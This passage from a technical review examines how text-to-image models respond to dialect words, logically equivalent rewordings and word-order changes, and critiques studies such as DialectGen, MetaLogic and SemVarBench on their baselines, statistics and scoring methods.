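Seventeen dialect speakers checked the pairs. To qualify, they had to name their own dialect and then get that dialect as their result in a quiz about which sentences sound acceptable. Two speakers judged each pair, and Zhou and colleagues kept it only if both said that the two prompts meant exactly the same thing and that the dialect prompt had no other reasonable reading in standard English. This removed 35.9% of the 6,552 prompts and left 4,200, or 2,100 pairs.

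Human checks like these are better evidence that two prompts mean the same thing than ProTIP's automatic filter, but they aren't perfect. The published *DialectGen* dataset pairs the dialect phrases "broken glass" and "a broken piece" with "broken mirror" and "a broken gun", although most readers wouldn't picture a mirror or a gun from the dialect versions. It also pairs "me and my large crew" with "me and my large friends", where "large" describes the people instead of the group. In such cases, a model can lose points for an image that fits a sensible reading of the prompt.

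### Measuring the drop

For a standard prompt $p^s$ and its dialect version $p^d$, a generator $G$ makes $n$ images from each, with different seeds. An alignment score $A$ compares all of them with the *standard* prompt:

$$\text{SAE}(p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A\big(p^s, G(p^s)_i\big), \qquad \text{Dialect}(p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A\big(p^s, G(p^d)_i\big),$$

$$\text{Drop}(p) = \frac{\text{SAE}(p) - \text{Dialect}(p)}{\text{SAE}(p)}.$$

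The paper doesn't give the value of $n$. The omission matters little for averages over hundreds of pairs but makes results for single words hard to interpret.

Zhou and colleagues write that they average the percentage drop over all prompt pairs, but their figures match the percentage drop in the average scores. With Indian English words in concise prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo's average VQAScore fell from 87.06 to 50.07 (out of 100), which is the 42.49% drop they report. Using the average scores gives less weight to pairs whose standard prompt already produces poor images.

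People also rated 5% of the outputs from 0 to 10, with three raters per image. They didn't need to know the dialect, because they compared each image with the standard prompt.

### Results by model and dialect

The table gives the average drop over the five dialects, in percent.

| Model | Concise, human rating | Concise, VQAScore | Concise, CLIPScore | Detailed, human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
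| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 29.8 | 27.1 | 10.3 | 16.6 |
| SDXL | 29.8 | 26.7 | 10.9 | 17.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 32.9 | 30.3 | 11.3 | 19.9 |
| Flux.1 dev | 36.4 | 32.3 | 10.9 | 23.3 |
| DALL-E 2 | 38.6 | 32.8 | 10.0 | 17.7 |
| DALL-E 3 | 26.6 | 24.4 | 9.3 | 12.2 |
| DALL-E 3 with prompt rewriting | 20.2 | 18.3 | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| gpt-image-1 | 22.2 | 19.2 | 7.7 | 9.0 |

The paper's abstract reports drops of 32% to 48% for state-of-the-art models, but the 48% figure comes from a video generator. For image generators, the drop in human ratings on concise prompts ranged from 20% to 39%. The newest image generator, OpenAI's gpt-image-1 from April 2025, was among the least affected.

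CLIPScore drops about a third as much as the human ratings, mainly because images that don't match the text still score well above zero. For Indian English, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo's CLIPScore fell from 30.8 to 25.3, a drop of 18%. If an unrelated image scores about 15, as *CAHS-Attack*'s results suggest, the drop measured from that baseline is 35%, which is closer to the 42% drop in VQAScore. Across models and prompt lengths, both automatic scores correlated strongly with the human ratings (0.97 for VQAScore and 0.92 for CLIPScore).

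On the same scale, Indian English words lowered Stable Diffusion 1.5's score by about 5.1 points. That is slightly more than the 4.4 points Stable Diffusion lost to typos that Gao and colleagues' program selected for their harm. An everyday word can therefore do as much damage as a typo chosen to do harm. The comparison is rough, because DialectGen's concise prompts are very short and the changed word is usually the most important one.

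The dialects differ more than the models do. This table gives the drop in VQAScore for concise prompts, in percent.

| Model | British | African American | Singaporean | Indian | Chicano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8.7 | 19.5 | 28.5 | 42.2 | 36.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 9.3 | 30.3 | 25.7 | 42.5 | 43.6 |
| Flux.1 dev | 10.8 | 30.6 | 32.6 | 42.6 | 44.6 |
| DALL-E 3 | 3.6 | 19.0 | 25.6 | 31.9 | 42.0 |
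| DALL-E 3 with prompt rewriting | 6.5 | 22.1 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 26.9 |
| gpt-image-1 | 5.2 | 26.1 | 12.0 | 26.5 | 26.1 |

Dialect grammar had far less effect than dialect words. In a smaller experiment, Zhou and colleagues applied African American grammar to 300 standard prompts, for example by changing "there is no food on the table" to "there ain't no food on the table". Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's VQAScore fell by 1.5% with the grammar alone, 23% with dialect words and 25% with both. This helps explain why HEIM, whose dialect test used altered spellings such as "gurl", found only small losses.

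### Why longer prompts reduce the drop

All the models did better with detailed prompts. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo's drop in human ratings shrank from 33% to 20%, and gpt-image-1's shrank from 22% to 9%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the extra clues a longer prompt gives about an unfamiliar word. In "a little girl wearing a pair of stylish white kicks", "wearing" suggests clothing and "pair" suggests shoes.

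In CLIP's encoder, these clues can directly affect the vector for "kicks" because they come before it. In "a large sotong in an aquarium with colorful coral", the useful clues come after "sotong", so they can't change its vector, though they do affect the end tokens.

The scoring may also account for part of the improvement. If a model draws a fish instead of a squid, the aquarium and the coral are still right, and a rater may give the image a fairly good score. With "a sotong on a counter", the same mistake leaves only the counter correct. The smaller drop therefore doesn't prove that the model understood more of the dialect words. Researchers could test this by using a vision-language model to check only whether the image contains a squid.

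### Unknown words and unknown meanings

Flux.1 dev failed to draw an eggplant when asked for a "brinjal". The model can connect the word with the vegetable only if the two appeared together often enough in its training data.

The African American word "whip", meaning a car, causes a different problem. The model learned the word, but from pictures of leather whips. The dataset pairs "a parked whip" with "a parked car", and people who know both meanings will choose the car because leather whips aren't parked. Zhou and colleagues found that the models tend to draw the standard meaning even when the context makes it very unlikely. DALL-E Mini, for instance, failed to draw a car for "A man driving his whip". Stable Diffusion 1.5 did somewhat better with this prompt, perhaps because "driving" suggests a car, though in some images the man's torso stuck out through the bodywork.

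To see how often models could have encountered such words in training, Zhou and colleagues examined two large datasets, LAION-2B (image captions) and mC4 (web text). Indian and Chicano words made up only 1% to 3% of the mentions of the things they name. When one of these words also had a standard meaning, 0% of its uses had the dialect meaning. British words made up 37% of the mentions in LAION-2B and 29% in mC4. Ambiguous British words had their British meaning in 26% of uses in LAION-2B and 15% in mC4. African American and Singaporean words were only slightly more common than Indian and Chicano ones.

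These shares fit the results, since the rarest words caused the largest drops and British words the smallest. But the evidence is indirect. Five dialects are too few to rule out other explanations, and OpenAI trained Stable Diffusion 1.5's text encoder on a different collection of captions.

### Missing vocabulary or instability

DialectGen's results point mainly to missing vocabulary, where a model never learned a word, rather than instability, where it learned the word but draws something else after a small, harmless change to the prompt. Zhou and colleagues swapped in British words in exactly the same way as the others. If replacing a word were harmful in itself, British words should have done similar damage, but for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo the drop was less than a quarter of that for Indian words.

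Human readers can have the same problem with dialect words they don't know, though nearly everyone can understand a simple typo. An American illustrator who has never seen "sotong" can't draw one without looking it up, but can easily work out that "squdi" means "squid".

Instability and missing vocabulary need different fixes. A developer can reduce instability by correcting the spelling or by training the encoder to give misspelled and correct words similar vectors. If the model doesn't know a word, someone has to teach it the word or translate the word first. Spelling correction can do harm in this case. When Zhou and colleagues had a language model revise "a photo of the matha", it changed "matha", which means a monastery in Indian English, to "math".

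The model has to learn that "whip" can also mean "car" without losing the word's original meaning. Training it to treat the two words as interchangeable would make it worse at drawing actual whips.

### Who bears the cost

The failures in DialectGen repeatedly affect the same groups of people, whereas anyone can make a typo. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that three in four English speakers have a dialect background other than Standard American or British English. These speakers can switch to the standard word only if they know it and realize that their own word caused the problem.

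The gap between standard and dialect prompts has persisted as image quality has improved. The average VQAScore on concise standard prompts rose from 78.8 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022, to 84.7 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, from 2024. With dialect words, it rose only from 57.7 to 59.1. Even gpt-image-1 scored only 72.9 with dialect words, lower than Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored on standard prompts.

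Dialect can also change an image in ways that alignment scores don't measure. Williams, Fitzmorris and colleagues (2024) found in *DrawL* that dialect grammar alone can systematically shift the skin tone and gender of the people in the images. Zhou and colleagues noticed something similar with Flux.1 dev, where the people in images for "A man selling brinjal" had darker skin than those for "A man selling eggplant", and the surroundings looked less upscale. The model had apparently learned some associations of the word "brinjal" without learning which vegetable it means.

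Some users may get no image because a safety filter blocks their prompt. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested filters on harmless prompts that a language model had translated into five dialects. An open-source filter called NSFW-T wrongly flagged 16% of the standard prompts, 32% of the African American English versions and 44% of the Chicano English versions. The rate barely changed for Indian English and fell for Jamaican English.

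To check whether any unusual text would have this effect, Kim and colleagues added random typos until the prompts were as far from the originals as the dialect versions were, as measured by CLIP's text vectors. These typos changed NSFW-T's rate by less than half a percentage point, so the filter was reacting to features of the dialects. Other filters behaved differently. LatentGuard flagged 2 to 5 percentage points more harmless prompts when they contained typos, and OpenAI's moderation service flagged almost no harmless prompts in any version. Native speakers didn't check the translations, so the rates may differ for prompts that people actually write.

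### Teaching the encoder new words

Zhou and colleagues' repair retrains only the text encoder. They keep a frozen copy of the original encoder, $\pi_0$, and train the new one, $\pi$, to give each dialect prompt the vector that the old one gave its standard version. For $N$ pairs, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{DL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(1 - \cos\big(\pi(p_i^d),\, \pi_0(p_i^s)\big)\Big).$$

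On its own, this would make the encoder treat every "whip" as a car. A second loss uses prompts with the standard meaning, such as "a leather whip on a table", and keeps their vectors close to the old ones. A third loss preserves how the encoder handles ordinary prompts. It compares each of 1,024 MS-COCO captions with the matching set of photographs, and penalizes the new encoder if its pattern of similarities differs from the old encoder's. Training takes less than an hour on one graphics card.

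The table compares this method with the alternatives on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using VQAScore out of 100. The last column gives scores for words like "whip" used in their standard meaning.

| Method | Dialect prompts | Ordinary standard prompts | Standard meaning of dialect words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 57.8 | 75.5 | 72.8 |
| General prompt rewriting | 58.5 | 74.0 | 71.3 |
| Translation by GPT-5 | 64.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 |
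| Fine-tuning the image network | 60.9 | 65.0 | 52.1 |
| Diffusion DPO | 63.5 | 63.9 | 50.3 |
| Encoder, first loss only | 78.0 | 67.1 | 46.3 |
| Encoder, all three losses | 77.7 | 74.8 | 71.2 |

With all three losses, the dialect score almost reached the 77.9 that the original model achieved on the standard versions of the same kinds of prompts. The abstract gives the improvement as 34.4% and the alternatives' improvements as below 7%, but the first figure is a relative increase and the second is in points. In points, the encoder method gained 19.9 and the best alternative, translation by GPT-5, gained 6.8.

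Fine-tuning the image network helped less and made images for standard prompts worse. One such method, Diffusion DPO, trains the network to prefer images from the standard prompt, but afterward the model sometimes drew a man selling purple pastries when asked for brinjal (eggplant). Translation did little damage but closed only a third of the gap, because the language model mistranslated some dialect words and left others unchanged. It turned the Singaporean "a guy feeling blur", meaning confused, into "a blurry guy". General rewriting had the same weakness, and it must also process every prompt, because the system can't reliably tell which ones are in dialect.

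The encoder method seems to lower the score on ordinary prompts only slightly, by 0.7 points, but the test used just 50 captions. If the change had a standard deviation of 20 points across captions, the standard error would be 2.8 points, so the true drop could be zero or several points. On SDXL, the method raised the dialect score from 62.5 to 86.0 and lowered the score on ordinary prompts by 0.8.

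It is also unclear whether the method helps with words outside its training data. Zhou and colleagues used 80% of the dataset for training and 10% for the final test, but they don't say whether they kept all the prompts for a word in the same part. If they split the prompts at random, nearly every word in the test also appeared in training. The results would show that the encoder can learn a list of words, which is useful, but developers would have to extend the list for each new dialect.

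### Regional spelling

Regional spellings such as "colour" and "color" or "grey" and "gray" fall between typos and dialect words. No published experiment seems to have tested them in image generators under controlled conditions. Xencreate's *Multi-Prompts using double colon* informally compares two Midjourney images for "organized colors" with two for "organised colours" and concludes that spelling can make a huge difference in short prompts, but four images are too few to support this.

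The controlled studies concern language models. *Spelling convention sensitivity in neural language models* (2023) tested British and American spelling in T5 and GPT2, and *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) examined bias towards American English. The first also gives examples of both spellings appearing together in Wikipedia and the British National Corpus. An encoder that often sees "grey" and "gray" in similar contexts has a good chance to learn that they mean the same. Together with the small drops for British words in DialectGen, this suggests that regional spelling does little harm to alignment. It might still affect an image's setting or style, for example by making a street look more British. Researchers could test both effects by generating images of "a gray house" and "a grey house" from the same large set of seeds.

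## Rewordings that should and should not change the picture

A prompt can also change without any misspelled or unfamiliar words. "A cat and a dog" and "a dog and a cat" describe the same scene, so an image generator should draw the same things for both. "A cat chasing a dog" and "a dog chasing a cat" also use the same words, but they describe different scenes, so the pictures should differ.

*MetaLogic* (Shen, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested only whether the picture stays the same when a prompt is replaced with a logically equivalent one. The images did not match in 59% of pairs for Flux.1 dev and 71% for DALL-E 3. Much of the mismatch may have causes other than the rewording, so these rates may overstate how often small rewordings spoil the picture.

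### Testing without a correct answer

Shen and colleagues used metamorphic testing, a method for checking software when nobody knows the correct output. For example, $\sin(x) = \sin(\pi - x)$ for every $x$, so a program that calculates sines contains an error if it gives different results for the two, even if the tester doesn't know the correct value. In *MetaLogic*, the two inputs are equivalent prompts, and the two images should show the same things. *ACTesting* (2023) had already applied metamorphic testing to five image generators. Across 142,170 images, its altered prompts lowered the match between text and image by 7.5% to 21.1%.

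The 800 prompt pairs in *MetaLogic* mention everyday things such as cats, dogs and apples. Most follow one of five laws of logic, including these three:

| Law | Prompt | Equivalent prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Commutative | There is a cat and a dog | There is a dog and a cat |
| Associative | There is both a cat and a dog, along with an apple | There is a cat, along with both a dog and an apple |
| Complement (double negation) | There is a cat and a dog | It is not the case that there is not a cat and a dog |

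The other two are the distributive law and De Morgan's laws, which relate "and", "or" and "not". Each law has four versions, one each for "and", "or", left and right, and top and bottom. Another group of prompts specifies between one and ten of something.

The commutative pair is easy, and most people would hardly notice the difference. The double negation is harder because the reader has to cancel out the two negatives. However, a generator can pass this test by accident if it responds to "cat" and "dog" and ignores "not", since it then draws the right picture for both prompts.

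To compare the two images, Shen and colleagues used Florence-2, a vision model that lists the objects in an image and draws a box around each. The images match if they contain the same kinds of objects in the same numbers. If the prompt specifies positions, the centres of the boxes must also be in the same order. For example, an image of one cat and one dog doesn't match an image of two cats and one dog.

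### Seeds and counting errors

The experiment lacks the most important control, generating two images from the *same* prompt to see how often they mismatch. Shen and colleagues also don't report fixing the seeds. Mächtle and colleagues found that a new seed can change an image more than a new phrase does, so some of these pairs would mismatch even if the wording had no effect.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a generator draws each object correctly 80% of the time, regardless of wording, and two wrong images never match. With two objects, an image is right 64% of the time, and both images in a pair are right 41% of the time. The mismatch rate is then

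$$1 - (0.8^2)^2 = 59\%.$$

With three objects, it is $1 - (0.8^3)^2 = 74\%$. The reported rates are close to these figures, except for distributive pairs, whose rate was clearly higher. Among pairs that name two objects, the rates were 54% for commutative, 52% for double negation and 59% for De Morgan. Among pairs that name three, they were 73% for associative and 86% for distributive.

Shen and colleagues conclude that mismatches increase with logical complexity. The calculation gives nearly the same pattern for a generator unaffected by the wording, so the number of objects could explain most of the increase. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of wording from ordinary drawing errors. Because the 80% is an assumption, the calculation doesn't prove that wording had no effect.

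Larger numbers make the problem worse. If someone asks twice for seven apples, and the generator draws five, six, seven, eight or nine with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%, the number of apples will differ between the two images 74% of the time, even though the prompt is identical. In *MetaLogic*, the mismatch rate was about 10% for prompts that asked for one of each thing and often above 70% for prompts that asked for seven or more. Mismatches were especially common for bananas, perhaps because photographs usually show them in bunches.

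Counting also helps to explain why DALL-E 3 did worse than Flux.1 dev. On "and" prompts without positions, Flux.1 dev had a mismatch rate of only 21%. The average for both models was 45.8%, so DALL-E 3's rate must have been about 71% if both received the same prompts. Shen and colleagues observed that DALL-E 3 tended to draw several of an object when the prompt asked for one, which is a fault but not a response to rewording.

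Using the same seed for both prompts would reduce the random variation but might not remove it. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) tested six image models and found that generating images in batches changed nearly every output, even with the prompt and seed fixed. A control that repeats the same prompt should therefore use the same batch size, numerical precision and graphics card as the main experiment.

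The detector makes some errors. Shen and colleagues checked samples of ten flagged pairs and found that about 90% were real mismatches. If that holds for all flagged pairs, the rates fall to about 53% for Flux.1 dev and 64% for DALL-E 3. They didn't report a similar check of the pairs the detector accepted, so the true rates could be higher if it missed some mismatches.

### Prompts with several correct pictures

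Metamorphic testing works only if each prompt has one correct outcome. "There is a cat or a dog" has at least two, since a picture of either animal is correct. Shen and colleagues avoided this problem by putting the same things on both sides of the "or", as in "a cat and a dog or a dog and a cat". These prompts have a single correct scene, but hardly anyone would write them.

The De Morgan prompts still have several correct pictures. Without its repetitions, one of them states that it is not the case that there is no cat and no dog. In logical notation, with $C$ for "there is a cat" and $D$ for "there is a dog", this is

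$$\neg(\neg C \land \neg D) = C \lor D.$$

The prompt requires at least one of the animals, so a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog both satisfy it. The detector still counts them as a mismatch.

Some distributive prompts are ambiguous in another way. One asks for either a cat, a dog and an apple, or *both* a cat, an apple and a dog *and* a dog, an apple and a cat. In logic, repeating a statement adds nothing, but in ordinary English the second option sounds like a request for two of each. An illustrator could reasonably draw two cats for this prompt and one cat for the prompt that is supposed to be equivalent.

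The published template for the number prompts may contain a mistake, because it pairs a cat and two dogs with two cats and a dog, which are different scenes. Shen and colleagues give a correct example elsewhere that only reverses the order, so the template may be a misprint. If they used it as printed, a generator that followed the prompts perfectly would fail every test with a number above one.

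The reported figures are also inconsistent. The mismatch rate for "or" prompts is 65.3% in the results, 75% in the discussion and 62% in the conclusion. Shen and colleagues write that they generated 1,600 images across both models, but 800 pairs require 1,600 images for each model.

The paper also acknowledges that the complicated "or" prompts may have skewed the results. In 8% of cases, an image contained written text, sometimes part of the prompt. This happened mostly with the longest "or" prompts, so it shows little about the minor rewordings that people use.

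### Left, right and the order of mention

The mismatch rate for Flux.1 dev rose from 21% on plain "and" prompts to an average of 63% when the prompt specified top and bottom, and to as much as 85% when it specified left and right. A generator that ignored position words and placed objects at random would give similar figures. If 79% of pairs match in their objects and two objects are in the same order half the time, the mismatch rate is $1 - 0.79 \times 0.5 = 61\%$. Three objects have six possible orders, which gives $1 - 0.79/6 = 87\%$. The high rates may therefore show that Flux.1 dev often ignores position words, however the prompt presents them.

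However, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Order Is Not Layout* that image generators usually put whatever comes first in the prompt on the left. They tested nine models with prompts that don't specify position, such as "a cat is standing and a dog is standing". They also used pairs with a conventional layout, such as the digits 3 and 9 on a clock face, where the 9 belongs on the left whichever digit comes first in the prompt. The table gives some of the results in percent, with the first column calculated from the published scores.

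| Model | First-named thing on the left | Correct layout, left-hand thing named first | Correct layout, right-hand thing named first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 76 | 83 | 24 |
| Flux.1 dev | 94 | 80 | 25 |
| Qwen-Image | 96 | 82 | 28 |
| DALL-E 3 | 85 | 88 | 18 |
| GPT-Image | 93 | 80 | 15 |
| Nano Banana | 91 | 93 | 18 |

This is much clearer evidence of an effect of wording than *MetaLogic*'s overall rates, because it can be compared with how much images from the same prompt vary. If Flux.1 dev puts the first-named animal on the left 94% of the time, two images from "a cat and a dog" have different layouts in about 11% of cases, compared with about 89% when one of the images comes from "a dog and a cat" instead.

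Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models learned this habit from their training data. In a sample of captioned web images from LAION that show two things side by side, the one mentioned first was on the left 89% of the time. The order of mention affects the layout early in generation. When the researchers reversed the order after the first step in Flux.1 dev, the layout followed the new order in about a quarter of cases. When they reversed it after five steps, the layout followed the new order in only 1% to 2%.

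For most users, swapping the positions of the cat and the dog does no harm, and *MetaLogic* ignores it unless the prompt specifies positions. When the prompt does, a generator that always puts the first-named animal on the left could pass or fail depending on how the equivalent prompt is worded. Given "a cat on the right and a dog on the left", it would wrongly put the cat on the left. If the equivalent prompt mentions the dog first, the second picture is correct and the pair counts as a mismatch. If the equivalent prompt is a double negation that still mentions the cat first, both pictures are wrong in the same way, and the pair passes.

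### Replacing one word

In an earlier test, *Uncovering Limitations in Text-to-Image Generation* (Feng, Sui and Zhang, 2023) compared each image with the changed prompt instead of with another image. The researchers made five variants of each of 250 MS-COCO captions by replacing words with others of the same grammatical type. Some replacements roughly preserve the meaning, such as "puppy" for "dog", and others change it, such as "traffic light" for "dog".

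The Structured Semantic Alignment score breaks the sentence into its grammatical parts and the image into objects and relationships. A trained network then measures how well the two structures match. Stable Diffusion scored 72.1 on the original captions, 70.4 with 13% of the words replaced and 62.1 with 54% replaced. Changing the relationship between two things lowered the score more (to 59.4) than changing the subject (67.2) or the object (64.1).

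The score measures how well the picture follows the new prompt, and some new prompts are harder to draw, so these drops don't show that the model is unstable. In one published example, a woman in a red and blue jacket becomes a cow in a red and blue jacket. Feng and colleagues don't report separate scores for replacements that preserve the meaning and those that change it, so their results can't show whether a model changes the picture only when the meaning changes.

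### Measuring the response to a change of meaning

*Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) separates rewordings that should change the picture from those that should not. Each sample in its benchmark, SemVarBench, contains an original sentence, a second that rearranges its words so that the meaning changes, and a third that rewords it without changing the meaning. The third may use a different order, the passive voice or a slight rephrasing.

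A language model that accepts images grades how well an image $I$ matches a sentence $T$. It gives up to 50 points for the objects and up to 50 for how they relate, and the total divided by 100 is the score $S(T, I)$. For an original sentence $T_a$ with image $I_a$, and a reworded sentence $T'$ with image $I'$, the response to the rewording is

$$\gamma(T') = |S(T_a, I') - S(T_a, I_a)| + |S(T', I') - S(T', I_a)|.$$

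Each term asks how much a sentence's score changes when one image replaces the other. If the images show the same scene, both terms should be close to zero. If the meaning has changed and each image follows its own sentence, both should be large. The final measure, SemVarEffect, is the response to the changed meaning minus the response to the unchanged meaning:

$$\kappa = \gamma(T_{\text{changed}}) - \gamma(T_{\text{same}}).$$

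In one of the published examples from DALL-E 3, the original sentence is "Four kids riding bikes on the street and one kid skateboarding." The changed sentence swaps the numbers, so that four children are skateboarding. The third sentence keeps the meaning and moves "on the street" to the front. GPT-4 Turbo gave these scores:

| Sentence | Original image | Image for changed meaning | Image for same meaning |
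|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Changed meaning | 0.30 | 0.83 | – |
| Same meaning | 0.90 | – | 0.93 |

The response to the changed meaning is $|0.55 - 0.80| + |0.83 - 0.30| = 0.78$. The response to the same meaning is $|0.93 - 0.80| + |0.93 - 0.90| = 0.16$. SemVarEffect is the difference between them, 0.62, which is a good result.

In theory, the best possible value is 1. Swapping words leaves the objects the same, so a mismatched image should still get its 50 points for objects. If it gets none for relationships, each term is 0.5 and the response is 1. Many swaps change only some of the relationships, so even a perfect generator would score below 1 on those samples.

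The subtraction is useful because it provides the kind of baseline that *MetaLogic* lacks. Random differences between seeds increase both responses by a similar amount, so they largely cancel out over many samples, but not within a single sample, because Zhu and colleagues generated only one image per sentence.

Grading errors can also distort single results. Another sample describes realistic paintings on a wall and abstract ones on the floor. GPT-4 Turbo gave the original image 0.65 for the original sentence but only 0.30 for a sentence with the same meaning. The image for the same-meaning sentence scored much higher against both sentences, so the sample's SemVarEffect was −0.70.

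### Results by model and category

The table gives the average scores for seven of the 13 models, with GPT-4o as the grader. Alignment is the average score for how well each image matches its own sentence.

| Model | Alignment | Response to changed meaning | Response to same meaning | SemVarEffect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| SDXL | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
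| PixArt-alpha | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Flux.1 dev | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| CogView3-Plus | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Ideogram 2 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 responded almost equally to rewordings that change the meaning and those that don't. The best models scored only 0.20 on SemVarEffect. DALL-E 3 had slightly higher average alignment than CogView3-Plus and Ideogram 2 but a lower SemVarEffect score, so good alignment doesn't guarantee that a model follows word order.

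CogView3-Plus and Ideogram 2 were the top two models with all four automatic graders that Zhu and colleagues used. Three people also rated 20 samples for each of four models, giving scores of 0.19 for both CogView3-Plus and Ideogram 2, 0.03 for DALL-E 3 and −0.12 for Midjourney V6. For CogView3-Plus, the human ratings had a correlation of 0.54 with GPT-4o's scores but only 0.27 with Gemini 1.5 Pro's, so the automatic scores are better suited to ranking models over hundreds of samples than to judging a single prompt.

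Results varied widely by the kind of change. This table gives SemVarEffect with GPT-4 Turbo as the grader:

| What the swap changes | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Flux.1 dev | DALL-E 3 | CogView3-Plus | Ideogram 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Material | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Relative height | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Number of things | −0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
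| Who does what to whom | −0.11 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Which thing is in which place | −0.01 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Direction of movement | 0.05 | −0.04 | 0.13 | 0.03 | −0.02 |

The models handled colour swaps best. Several could distinguish a man in a purple shirt with a brown suitcase from a man in a brown shirt with a purple one. They did much worse when the swap moved objects between places, such as by putting the teddy bear on the shelf and the toy car on the bed. Each category has at most 50 samples, so small differences between models mean little.

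A separate experiment illustrates these failures. Zhu and colleagues generated 30 images each for "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog". DALL-E 3 drew the first correctly in 21 images and the second in only four. CogView3-Plus drew the first correctly in eight images and the second in none. In 18 of its images for "a cat chasing a dog", the dog was chasing the cat. The models apparently draw the more familiar scene regardless of word order.

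The benchmark scores don't measure everyday failure rates, because Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose hard samples. They generated images with leading models, including DALL-E 3, and kept samples with low alignment. That selection may also have put DALL-E 3 at a disadvantage.

The rewordings that changed the meaning also changed less of the text, with an average edit distance of 13 from the original, compared with 32 for those that kept the meaning. If a model responds more to larger changes in the text, this imbalance lowers its SemVarEffect. Matching the edit distances would make the comparison fairer.

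### Why stability alone can mislead

A generator that ignored the prompt and always drew the same cat and dog would have a mismatch rate of 0% in *MetaLogic*. It would also seem unaffected by typos in any experiment that measures only the drop in alignment, because its alignment would be equally poor with and without them. Measuring stability and sensitivity separately reveals the problem. The table gives ideal values without random variation.

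| Generator | Response to changed meaning | Response to same meaning | SemVarEffect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the meaning | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ignores word order | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Responds to every new order alike | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

SemVarEffect alone can't distinguish the last two generators, so researchers need to report both responses as well as the difference between them.

By GPT-4o's scores, PixArt-alpha and Ideogram 2 were about equally stable when the prompt's meaning stayed the same (0.26 and 0.27), but Ideogram 2 responded much more strongly when the meaning changed (0.46, compared with 0.29). A test of stability alone would not detect this difference.

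In an extreme example from SemVarBench, DALL-E 3 was given the sentence "A robot is serving tea to a group of children next to a parent" and a version that swaps the robot and the parent. Every combination of sentence and image scored between 0.93 and 0.95 for alignment, so the response was 0.00 for a rewording with the same meaning and 0.03 for the swap. The result looks perfectly stable, with excellent alignment.

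Some of the error may come from the grader, however. A picture in which only the robot serves tea should score poorly for the sentence in which the parent serves it. Either both were serving in the pictures, or GPT-4 Turbo failed to detect which one was. Testing sensitivity therefore requires a grader that is itself sensitive to word order, which rules out CLIPScore for many of these sentences.

Training can make a model more sensitive to word order without teaching it which changes alter the meaning. Zhu and colleagues trained SDXL's text encoder to prefer images that match the word order and tested it on sentences comparing heights. Its response to rewordings that changed the meaning rose from 0.34 to 0.40, but its response to those that preserved the meaning rose from 0.23 to 0.53, so SemVarEffect fell from 0.10 to −0.13.

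Images can also stay similar across rewordings because of stereotypes. *ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) generated 66,240 images of people in 92 occupations with SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux.1 and Qwen-Image. Clothes and tools typical of each job remained common when the study reworded the prompts and when it moved the people to places and activities unrelated to their jobs. If a doctor exercising in a park still wears a white coat, the coat probably appears under every wording because the model strongly associates it with doctors, rather than because the model follows the prompt well.

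## What happens to a changed word inside the text encoder

Most of the experiments so far compared prompts with finished images, so they couldn't show whether a fault arose in the text encoder or in the image network. The encoder can give a changed word the wrong vectors, or the image network can fail to draw what the vectors describe. Researchers can distinguish these causes by altering the vectors directly.

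### Finding the token that carries a word's meaning

Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) altered vectors in this way in *Follow the Flow*, which appeared at the ACL conference in 2026. They worked mainly with Flux.1 schnell, whose encoder is T5. Their method, patching, tests one token at a time:

1. Encode the whole prompt, which gives a vector $e_i$ for each token.
2. Encode a sequence of the same length that contains only padding, which gives "empty" vectors $p_i$.
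3. Keep the vector of the token under test and replace all the others with empty ones.
4. Generate images from the result.
5. Ask a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, whether the images show what the word names.

With $m_i = 1$ for a token to keep and $m_i = 0$ for every other token, the image network receives

$$v_i = m_i\,e_i + (1 - m_i)\,p_i.$$

The replacement happens after encoding, so the remaining vector keeps whatever the encoder added to it from the rest of the prompt.

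T5 splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only the vector for "lic" produces a pelican. Kaplan and colleagues treat a fixed expression like a single word. In "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", the token "Gate" is enough to produce the bridge. Across about 1,050 prompts, 89% of words and expressions had at least one token that could produce them on its own, and usually only one or two could. In words and expressions with several tokens, 52% of the tokens did not produce the word or expression.

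Kaplan and colleagues then generated images without those unproductive tokens. The share of images that matched the prompt rose from 84.1% to 87.6%, which the paper reports as 21% fewer errors. Removing the tokens broke 2% of the prompts that had already worked. Some of the gain may come from the grading, because Qwen2-VL was used both to determine which tokens to remove and to judge the results.

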